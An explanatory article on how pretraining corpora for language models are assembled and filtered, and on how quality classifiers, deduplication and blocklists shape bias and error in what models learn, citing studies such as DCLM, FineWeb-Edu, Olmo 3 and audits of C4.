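# Bias and error in the text that language models are trained on

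## How a pretraining corpus is built

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its pretraining corpus. It learns by repeatedly guessing the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The corpora behind the leading models of 2026 hold more than ten trillion tokens. Much of that text comes from the public web, which includes encyclopedias and court records as well as advertising, rumour, propaganda and honest mistakes, and no team of people could read more than a small fraction of it. Researchers, company staff and owners decide what goes in, and software applies their choices. Their decisions and the text available to them give every corpus a particular make-up, which the model picks up along with grammar and facts.

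Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user types. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, a much shorter round of training on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers.

### What the model learns from its text

At each step of pretraining the model sees the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software then looks up the token that does follow and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

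$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with adjustable numbers $\theta$ assigns to a token. The penalty is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Training changes $\theta$ to make the total penalty as small as possible. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out that this is equivalent to finding the model under which the corpus is most likely.

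A model lowers its training loss by giving some probability to the disputed or mistaken statements in its corpus. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give "The capital of France is Copenhagen" as an example of harmful training text. Suppose a corpus contains "The capital of France is" a hundred times, followed by "Paris" 97 times and "Copenhagen" three times. A model that gives Paris the probability $p$ and Copenhagen the rest has a total loss of $-97\log p - 3\log(1-p)$ on those words, which is smallest at $p = 0.97$. If the model gave Paris all the probability, the three Copenhagens would make its loss infinite. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this loss as a "coverage metric", meaning that a model has to cover as much of its text as it can, including the odd parts, to score well.

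The general result has the same shape. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) writes the expected loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta) + \text{const}$$

where the first term measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the frequencies in the data. Minimising the loss pulls the two together. There is no term for truth. Reverse the proportions in the example and the best-scoring model names Copenhagen 97 times in a hundred.

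The model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so it matches proportions within a context. The opening lines of a geography textbook may produce a different distribution from the opening lines of a joke page. Real models match these proportions only approximately, and post-training shifts their answers. Still, the proportions of the text are the starting point, and the rest of the process consists largely of people and software changing them.

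### From the crawl to a pool of text

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a non-profit organisation. *Dolma* (2024), which describes one such corpus, reports that the archive has gathered over 250 billion pages since 2007. The pages come in snapshots, each a new crawl outwards from a list of starting addresses. This raw material is already skewed towards certain kinds of page. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) ran classifiers over more than 90 snapshots and found that news articles, blogs, and the home pages of organisations, products and people together make up over 65% of the documents. Finance, law and science are among the least common subjects.

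The best-documented case of what happens next is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code along with its models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) started with 104 snapshots that ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents.

Text extraction comes first. A stored web page is mostly code, menus and notices, and an extraction program tries to pick out the article. The choice of program affects both how much text is extracted and how well models trained on it perform. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), a naive method yielded about 100 billion tokens per crawl and a more careful tool, Trafilatura, about 45 billion. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) held the later filters fixed and compared Trafilatura and another tool, Resiliparse, with the plain-text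 files that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on either tool's output scored at least 2.5 points higher on a set of 22 tests than models trained on the Common Crawl files. Resiliparse ran eight times faster than Trafilatura, so the DCLM team adopted it, and the Olmo team later did the same.

Next, a small classifier predicts each document's language. *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus of pages from 2013 to 2024, keeps only documents that score above 0.5 for English. With nearly the same threshold, the *Dolma* pipeline discarded 61.7% of its data by size. For an English-only corpus, this step removes all text in other languages, regardless of its quality.

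Rule-based filters then discard documents that look like rubbish. The Olmo team's software first excludes sites on a blocklist aimed at spam and pornography. It then drops documents that are very short or very long, that contain too many symbols or too few letters, or that include common spam phrases. A repetition rule splits each document into lines, paragraphs and short runs of words, and rejects it if too many of them are copies of one another. Mohri and colleagues describe another widespread rule, which requires a document to contain at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight ordinary English words, including "the", "of" and "with". All of these rules test form, so a cleanly written article passes even if every fact in it is wrong. After these filters and the language filter, 38.8 billion of Olmo's 252.6 billion documents remained.

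### Duplicates

Web crawls collect the same text many times because crawlers revisit sites and sites copy each other. Ettinger and colleagues removed the copies in three rounds. Exact matching reduced the collection to 12.8 billion documents. A search for near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, reduced it to 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut the extra copies of any passage of 500 bytes or more that occurred repeatedly, which removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

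Developers remove duplicates mainly for efficiency, since training on the same page a tenth time adds little. But because the training objective gives more weight to text that appears more often, removing copies also changes how much each text counts. A news agency story that five hundred papers printed word for word now counts about as much as one person's blog post. This reduces the weight of syndicated falsehoods and widely reprinted corrections alike, but not of a claim that five hundred writers have each put in their own words. Ettinger and colleagues point out that frequent copying is itself a weak sign of quality, which they chose to discard at this stage and partly make up for later.

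Corpus builders must also choose which copy of a duplicated document to keep. The Olmo pipeline keeps the most recent. Parmar and colleagues had earlier tested this choice on a smaller model and found that keeping the oldest copy worked better, with an average test score of 60.5 against 58.9 for the newest. If a page's owner has quietly revised it, the choice determines which version of events the model learns, but neither team gives any reason for such choices other than test scores.

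### What survives the classifier

After the rules are applied, a trained quality filter, which is a small classifier, scores each document by how closely it resembles examples the curators consider good. DCLM's pipeline keeps the high-scoring documents and discards the rest. The Olmo team instead divided the web text into 24 topics and used its classifier to divide each topic into 20 grades of quality. It could then draw more or less heavily from each of the 480 bins.

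Mohri and colleagues measured how much text these steps leave by running DCLM's filtering code on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's extracted Common Crawl text.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Common-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| All the rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier open corpus | 13% |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 2.1% |

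RefinedWeb's rules include the three single filters listed above them, and the DCLM pipeline adds deduplication and the quality classifier. Of every 1,000 tokens, the English filter leaves 282, the other rules reduce that to 130, and the last two steps leave 21. The English filter removes the most tokens, but the last two steps remove the largest share of what reaches them, about 84% of the English text that passed every rule. Mohri and colleagues note that duplicates are probably rare in so small a sample, which suggests that the classifier removes most of that text. The proportion kept is similar at full size, where DCLM reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%.

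A corpus of this kind therefore represents the web poorly. When 98% of the tokens are removed, even a modest bias in the classifier can greatly change the makeup of what remains. The direction of that change depends on which texts the curators used as examples.

### Mixture weights and the last stage

Curators rarely train on web pages alone. They add code, academic papers and reference works, and they set mixture weights, which determine each source's share of the training text. In Olmo 3's main mix, web pages make up 76.1% of tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

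Many teams have set such weights by hand, based on their own sense of which sources are good. Ettinger and colleagues instead trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture. They then picked the mixture with the best predicted results, subject to a limit on how often any source could repeat. It had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. When the team switched to tests that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, the search produced a different mixture for each, so the weights depend on the choice of tests at least as much as on any property of the text.

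Corpus builders can also give pages more weight by repeating them. In one of the team's illustrations, the bottom 40% of a topic by quality score is removed and the top 5% appears seven times. A classifier's score can therefore give one page seven times as much influence on the loss as another page on the same subject.

The last stage, midtraining, uses a smaller and more heavily selected set of text. Olmo 3's midtraining set has 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the size of the main mix. High-scoring web pages make up 22.5% of it. More than half is synthetic text, which other models wrote or rewrote: worked mathematics problems, Python code, multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini derived from Reddit threads, and reading exercises that a Qwen model derived from Wikipedia. To decide whether to include a dataset, the team typically did a short training run on five billion tokens of it mixed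 with five billion tokens of web text, then compared the scores with those from a run on web text alone.

Curators do select for truth indirectly, by keeping the data that raises scores on benchmarks whose questions have right answers. But those questions mostly concern mathematics, code, reading comprehension and academic knowledge, so a dataset could raise every score and still be wrong or one-sided about a recent war.

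### From upvotes to classifiers

*Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture by Held, who worked on the pretraining data of Meta's Llama 3 and 4, traces how selection reached this point. BERT, Google's 2018 model, learned from Wikipedia and a collection of books, about three billion tokens in total, and its developers took the quality of both for granted. For GPT-2, in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts that had at least three upvotes, which favoured the genres popular on Reddit, especially news. Google built its C4 corpus the same year by filtering a Common Crawl snapshot with handwritten rules. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell GPT-2's corpus from raw Common Crawl, and kept the crawled pages that it classified as part of GPT-2's corpus. The preferences of Reddit's voters therefore influenced the selection of pages they had never voted on. Llama 3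 and 4, DCLM and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC also use trained classifiers, with other examples in place of the Reddit links.

### What the leading companies disclose

It is hard to establish how closely the largest commercial models follow this recipe. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, names a single text dataset, Common Crawl, and mentions filtering for quality and safety without describing a method. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed and synthetic data, some users' conversations and "acquired physical texts", but does not give the share of each. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions removing duplicates and "quality filtering", but does not explain what counts as quality.

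European law now requires summaries of this kind, and AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Ireland, grades them. By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. AIAL gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5 a C, and gave both a D+ for usefulness. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls and that most had not said which version of Common Crawl they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred indicators and found an average of about 40, down from 58 the year before, with training data among the most opaque subjects. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose far more if it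 wants to.

Detailed knowledge of corpora therefore comes almost entirely from open projects such as Olmo and DCLM. Statements about what the leading companies filter, and why, are mostly inferences from those projects and from occasional insider accounts such as Held's.

### Slant and error

People who complain about bad training data often have two different faults in mind, error and slant. An error is a false statement, regardless of who made it or why. Slant is a systematic tilt towards one side in a dispute. Suppose a corpus accurately reports every strike on civilians by one army in a war but omits those by the other. It contains no errors, yet a model that matches its proportions will describe a war in which only one side kills civilians. A corpus that gives both armies equal coverage but gets dates, places and casualty figures wrong at random has many errors and no slant. Propaganda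 often combines the two faults by mixing carefully chosen true reports with a few invented ones.

A curator can in principle find errors by checking each statement against the world, but this doesn't work for slant, which can lie entirely in the proportions between documents. To measure slant, someone must first decide what the right proportions would be. Reducing error can also increase slant. If a curator drops every outlet with a poor record for accuracy, the corpus will contain fewer errors, but if those are the only outlets that cover some region, it will also lose what people there write about their own region.

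The false claims in a conspiracy theory or an official falsification are consistent wherever they appear, while slips of the pen are random. This makes the consistent errors much harder to distinguish from knowledge for a program that learns by finding regularities.

### Five views of what to do

Many developers favor filtering for quality because models trained on selected text do better on tests for the same amount of computation. Critics distrust every filter because each reflects somebody's idea of good writing or sound opinion. Others argue that copyright, website owners' refusals, licensing deals and commercial pressure determine most of a corpus before any filter runs. More recently, some have proposed using a model to correct or rephrase documents that a filter would discard. Mohri and colleagues argue for leaving the text unfiltered because, in their experiments, large enough models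 with enough training did best on the raw crawl.

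## The case for filtering by quality

The argument for filtering starts with the computation needed to train a model, which grows with the number of tokens in its training data. A page of advertising takes as much computation to process as a page of a chemistry textbook, so a developer who trains on the raw crawl uses much of a fixed supply of computation on text that hardly anyone would want a model to imitate. Several teams have tested how much filtering helps by training otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered text.

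### How a classifier filter works

Curators combine their good examples with a similar number of random web pages and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then gives every page in the pool a score between 0 and 1, estimating how likely the page is to belong to the good group. The curators keep the highest-scoring pages, often about a tenth of the pool. Because the classifier has to run over billions of pages, it must use little compute per page, and it is usually far simpler than the model trained on the pages it selects.

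For the DCLM pipeline, Li and colleagues filtered pages with fastText, a program that scores a document from the words in it. They trained it on examples of good text from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They then kept the 10% of pages that scored highest.

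FineWeb-Edu, a corpus from the company Hugging Face, replaces the hand-picked examples with a language model's grades. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A page earned its first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic and its fifth for being outstandingly suited to a classroom. The team aimed the instructions at school level to keep Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

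Grading all 15 trillion tokens of the parent corpus, FineWeb, with a model as large as Llama would have been too expensive. The team therefore trained a small model on 410,000 of Llama's grades to predict the grades it would give other pages. Running the small model on the whole corpus took 6,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. The team kept pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens.

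### The gains

Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on the DCLM corpus. It scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Averaged across 53 tests, it did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less computation. That comparison reflects the whole DCLM recipe, including text extraction and deduplication, not just quality filtering.

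The FineWeb-Edu experiment isolates the classifier's effect better. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Each MMLU question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of 25%, and the filter raised the model's margin above guessing from 8 points to 12. The difference in the amount of training text needed was more striking, as the FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best open corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion.

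Other teams have found similar gains. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) extends classifier filtering to languages other than English and reports matching the MMLU score of unfiltered training with as little as 15% of the tokens. In *TBDFILTERING* (2026), Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google grouped similar web pages and had a language model grade samples from each group, using the FineWeb-Edu instructions. They trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes, from 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on 172 billion tokens each. With equal computation, the models trained on the top-scoring pages did better across eight benchmarks than those trained on a random sample. Developers still use these filters. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its sources, along with a mathematics corpus selected by a similar 0-to-5 classifier.

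A strict filter leaves little text for a long training run. Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a run of that length would go through FineWeb-Edu more than eleven times. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), who built Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus, make this objection to both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. They still selected text by quality, but instead of having one classifier discard nine pages in ten, they combined several classifiers, relied less on handwritten rules and had a model rephrase some of the text. Models with 8 billion parameters trained for a trillion tokens on the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than models trained on DCLM. Mohri and colleagues' argument for using the raw crawl also depends on long training runs, for which good text is scarce.

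### How benchmarks define quality

These projects could filter by quality without defining good writing. For DCLM, Li and colleagues tried several sets of example texts, trained a model on the pages each set selected, and compared the models' test scores. The mixture of chatbot answers and Reddit explanations beat more conventional choices, including Wikipedia, by at least 3.5 points in average score across 22 tests. The researchers chose the mixture because of those scores, so a page in DCLM counts as good if it resembles those answers and explanations.

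Penedo and colleagues applied the same method to almost every decision about FineWeb. For each candidate rule, they trained two small models on different random samples of the text left after applying the rule, usually about 28 billion tokens, and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. They trained more than 70 models in total, using about 80,000 hours of H100 time. To find new rules, they compared a better and a worse version of one old snapshot on more than 50 properties, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation. This gave 16 candidate rules, and they added the three that raised the scores most to the pipeline. One drops any page where 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation.

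This procedure is especially useful because it can prove curators wrong. Penedo and colleagues had expected that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once would improve the corpus, but it barely changed the scores. They then took a 2013 snapshot, of which only a tenth had survived, and trained one model on the surviving text and another on the removed text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more advertising and lists of keywords, because good pages tended to reappear in later snapshots and so lost their older copies. The team went back to removing duplicates within each snapshot separately.

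The choice of benchmarks therefore matters a lot. Penedo and colleagues picked tests on which a small model scores above chance, improves steadily during training and gets similar results when trained on different samples of the same text. These requirements are sensible for experiments on small models, but they exclude tests of any ability that appears only in larger ones. They also include no rule about which subjects the tests should cover.

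The remaining tests did not all favour the same text. The team chose a grade of 3 as a compromise between exams such as MMLU and tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The FineWeb-Edu model also predicted academic papers better than the FineWeb model did, but it predicted general web pages and Reddit threads worse. On papers from a large archive of physics and mathematics, its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, where lower is better) was 23, compared with 32 for the FineWeb model. On C4, Google's corpus of ordinary web text, its perplexity was 15.6, compared with 12.7 for the FineWeb model. A developer who wanted a model of everyday writing could reasonably prefer the unfiltered corpus.

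### Why the filters work

In a study at Apple, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that the gains do not come from the filter finding more text like the good examples, as many developers say. They filtered a large web corpus using several sets of good examples, kept larger or smaller shares, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the results. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter was collecting text similar to the good examples, the models should also have become better at predicting those examples. In most cases, their predictions improved at first and then got worse. With two of the sets, the models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

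Their explanation follows from what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of good and ordinary documents, gives a document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is the probability of such a document among the good examples and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ its probability on the web. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Suppose that plain factual answers make up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked exam solutions make up 5% of the good examples and 0.5% of the web. The plain answers score 0.67 and the exam solutions 0.91. A strict filter keeps the exam solutions and drops the plain answers, although the good set contains four times as many plain answers.

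Even among the good examples, the filter therefore favours those least like the rest of the web. Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one good set into tenths by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the top-scoring tenth and got much worse at predicting the bottom-scoring tenth. The top tenth was also closer to the benchmark questions. Further training on that tenth improved a larger model's score on the easy ARC questions, while the same amount of training on the full set did not.

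In another experiment, the researchers used a first round of filtering to build a set of good text large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set as the good examples for a second filter, and a model trained on the pages it selected reached 53.8%. The researchers take this as evidence that filtered text can be better to train on than the good text itself. But their good set was the top 20% of the web corpus and the second filter kept the top 1%, so the experiment also compares a loose filter with a strict one.

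They then asked whether the classifier's scores measure quality in any general sense. They reasoned that a model should learn faster from cleaner text, and might even predict messy text better than a model trained on messy text. This happened when they made the messy text by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when they used pages ranked by the classifier. They concluded that this kind of filtering is only "a way to better align with downstream evaluations".

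Supporters of filtering can accept most of this. Exam questions in science and reading comprehension overlap with what people ask an assistant, so a filter that favours text suited to those questions is useful. Although the experiments used small models and relied mostly on one benchmark, they showed the gains in accuracy that supporters claim. However, they weaken the case that a higher score means a better corpus in general, especially for subjects that the benchmarks leave out.

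### The trade-off with toxicity

Earlier experiments had already cast doubt on the idea of a single scale of quality. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, on different versions of two older corpora. They filtered for quality using a classifier that Google had built for its own models, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as examples of good text. They filtered for toxicity (insults, threats and obscenity) using Google's Perspective API, which had been trained on readers' ratings of online comments. They also reversed each filter, removing the text with the best scores. After pretraining, they gave every model the same further training on question-answering tasks and compared the results with those of a model trained on all of C4.

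| Text removed from C4 | Share of text left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, light filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, heavy filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic, light filter | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, heavy filter | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

The quality filter helped even when it removed more than half of the text. This is good evidence for filtering by quality, since training on less text usually makes a model worse. But the filter also made the models produce more toxic text. The toxicity filter reduced toxic output, but it made the models worse at answering questions and at recognising toxic language, which a model must do to moderate a forum. The models that recognised toxic language best had trained on text from which the researchers had removed the pages that were least toxic.

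Part of the reason is that toxic text is often well written. Books scored high for quality and also contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. This can't be the whole explanation, because removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output. The gains in question answering were uneven. The light quality filter improved results on academic and biomedical questions by about 6%, although the classifier had rated writing in those fields among the worst. Results on questions about books fell, even though books were rated highly. Longpre and colleagues say that they had no ground truth for quality or toxicity, and that "quality" and "toxic" in their results refer only to a classifier's scores.

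### Removing a whole subject

Classifiers work better when curators want to remove something more definite than low-quality text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for knowledge a developer might want to keep out of a model. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu after removing its medical content, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored at about chance level. Token filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology but did not noticeably lower it in other subjects.

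The effect of removing medical tokens from the training data grew with the size of the model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computation to about a thirtieth, partly because medical remarks are scattered through documents on other subjects.

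In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, to remove documents on one area of biology that has dangerous uses. Their strictest filter used a list of telltale terms and discarded 8% to 9% of documents. A less strict version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the computation used in training. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering a corpus does little to control what a model does with pages it reads later, for example through a search engine.

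These experiments are the best evidence that selecting text before training can shape what a model knows, but they also show two limits. *DETER* (2026) points out that a model can still learn the unwanted subject from documents the filter misses, and that it loses useful text when the filter flags documents wrongly. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also still answer questions about it. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false answers to health questions, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A model might similarly invent claims about a disputed war if a curator deleted everything about it to avoid bias.

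### Quality without truth

A subject is easy to recognise because it has its own vocabulary. A page recommending a proven heart drug and one recommending a quack remedy both use cardiology terms, so a filter that removes medical text removes both, and a filter that selects good explanations may keep both. Separating them requires checking which treatment works, and none of the filters described here does that.

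For FineWeb-Edu, Llama was instructed to grade pages on relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear style and suitable difficulty, but not on accuracy. It may still mark down an error that it happens to recognise. To validate the small model that applies the grades, Penedo and colleagues compared its grades with a further 50,000 of Llama's, which they treated as correct. The comparison therefore measured how closely the small model reproduced Llama's grading of classroom usefulness. A well-organised school lesson that repeats a government's false account of a famine could earn all five points, while a survivor's accurate but rambling account might earn only one.

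## The case that filters carry their makers' beliefs

A curator who trains a classifier has to give it examples of good text, and no fact about the web determines which examples to use. Critics of filtering argue that a curator who picks encyclopedia articles over family blogs, or chatbot answers over court transcripts, does so because of an idea about what good writing is and what a model is for. That idea may be unconscious and need not be political. The classifier then applies it to billions of pages the curator will never see. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford, gives the definition of quality filters as an example of how developers' values end up in their models.

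### Who wrote the good examples

Gururangan, Card and colleagues made the argument most fully in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They began by examining who writes and chooses the text in three sources that developers then treated as good: Wikipedia, books, and web pages popular on Reddit. Wikipedia has fewer female than male editors, and relatively few editors from rural areas. Seven of the ten people mentioned most in its English edition are US presidents. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. In an open copy of the corpus of Reddit-linked pages, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sites were large British and American news outlets. The researchers call the resulting preference a "language ideology", a term from sociolinguistics for unspoken assumptions about which kinds of language are correct or valuable.

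This doesn't prove anything about filters, because a classifier trained on Wikipedia might learn only to reject advertising and broken pages, whoever wrote them. To test this, the researchers needed many texts of the same kind, along with records of how their writers' circumstances differed.

### The GPT-3 filter and the school newspapers

"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" uses 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 on the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers, because a school's postcode links it to census data. The paper scores text with a version of GPT-3's quality filter rebuilt from OpenAI's description. The filter is a logistic regression, which scores a document by adding up weights for its words and short phrases. Its training text included 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a book collection and pages linked from Reddit as good examples, and 240 million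 words of Common Crawl as ordinary examples. The rebuilt filter correctly classified 91.7% of new text from these sources.

School articles scored lower than professional news, as expected, but the differences among school articles are more informative. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

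Gururangan and colleagues next averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and estimated the effect of each circumstance while holding the others fixed.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County population 14 percentage points more urban | +1 point |
| 17 percentage points more local adults with degrees | +1 point |
| Local home values twice as high | +1 point |
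| Four times as many students | +1 point |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is small, but most tend to occur together. One school might be in a wholly urban county where 70% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, and another in a wholly rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. The estimates imply a gap of about 13 points between their newspapers. But all the circumstances together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample included only schools that used one company's website template, and it probably missed the poorest and richest schools.

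A filter that rewards polished writing will remove more of what people write in poor and rural places, including what they write about those places. A curator may want that text for what it reports, even if it is less polished. A defender of the filter could say that it only detected better writing, since a wealthy school can afford a journalism teacher. The researchers had expected well-funded schools to produce more professional text.

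### Polish and factual reliability

Selecting for polished writing would at least reduce error if polished writing were also more accurate. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by comparing the quality scores of 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site had judged factually reliable with those of 7,700 from outlets it had judged unreliable. They found no significant difference (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored as high quality. The site rated whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet also publishes accurate stories, which would reduce any difference in scores. But with more than 17,000 articles, a large difference in favor of reliable news should have been easy to detect.

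Two further comparisons suggest that the filter didn't measure writing skill well either. On 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays about whether advertisements oversell products scored roughly 70 points higher than essays about whether to travel in a group, which drew more on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fiction.

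### Ten million websites

School newspapers are a narrow kind of text, and GPT-3's filter was only one of several in use. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites. Six of the filters measured quality and four identified English. The researchers looked for sites with an "about" page, where the owner says who they are, and used software to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran the filters on another page from the same site.

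The researchers compared the filters in two tests, one that kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages and one that removed only the bottom tenth. A filter that ignored a page's subject and author would keep 10% of every group in the first test and remove 10% in the second. The classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 43% of the pages by game developers and 32% of those from news and media sites. In the second test, it removed 31% of the pages by home inspectors. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone kept about a third of the pages by sopranos and composers. Each filter favoured the subjects its training examples covered, so changing the examples changed which professions' pages were kept.

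Some results went against the critics' expectations. Lucy and colleagues had predicted that the filters would favour organisations, which can pay editors, over individuals. Instead, the filters favoured individuals. A widely used set of handwritten rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on the five model-based quality filters, but the relationship was weak. The researchers found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages.

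The language filters showed the clearest regional effect. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English-language site from East Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because many of the East Asian sites were equipment catalogues, which score badly wherever they come from. But the software also mistook the names of local people and places for another language, and it penalised pages that offered the same text in English and Chinese. Asian sites still had the lowest scores for English after the researchers controlled for subject matter.

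Subject generally affected the quality classifiers' scores more than region or type of author did. The problem therefore looks more like a preference for certain subjects than prejudice against certain people, and its social effects depend on who writes about what. The researchers tested each filter alone, whereas real pipelines apply several in sequence.

### The C4 blocklist

A blocklist of words expresses its makers' beliefs more openly, since anyone can read it. Google's C4 corpus left out every document containing any word from a list of obscenities, slurs and sexual terms, first compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without this rule and compared the results. The rule cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from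 198 billion to 156 billion, because longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word.

In a sample of 100,000 of the removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations than documents that mentioned any other identity the researchers checked. When they read 50 removed documents that contained "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage.

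The audit's best-known figures concern dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in a variety associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. To assign dialects, Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to census data on race. That program is unreliable on web pages. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues had three native speakers check documents that it had labelled as African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the program had rated 50% to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it had rated more than 90% likely. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

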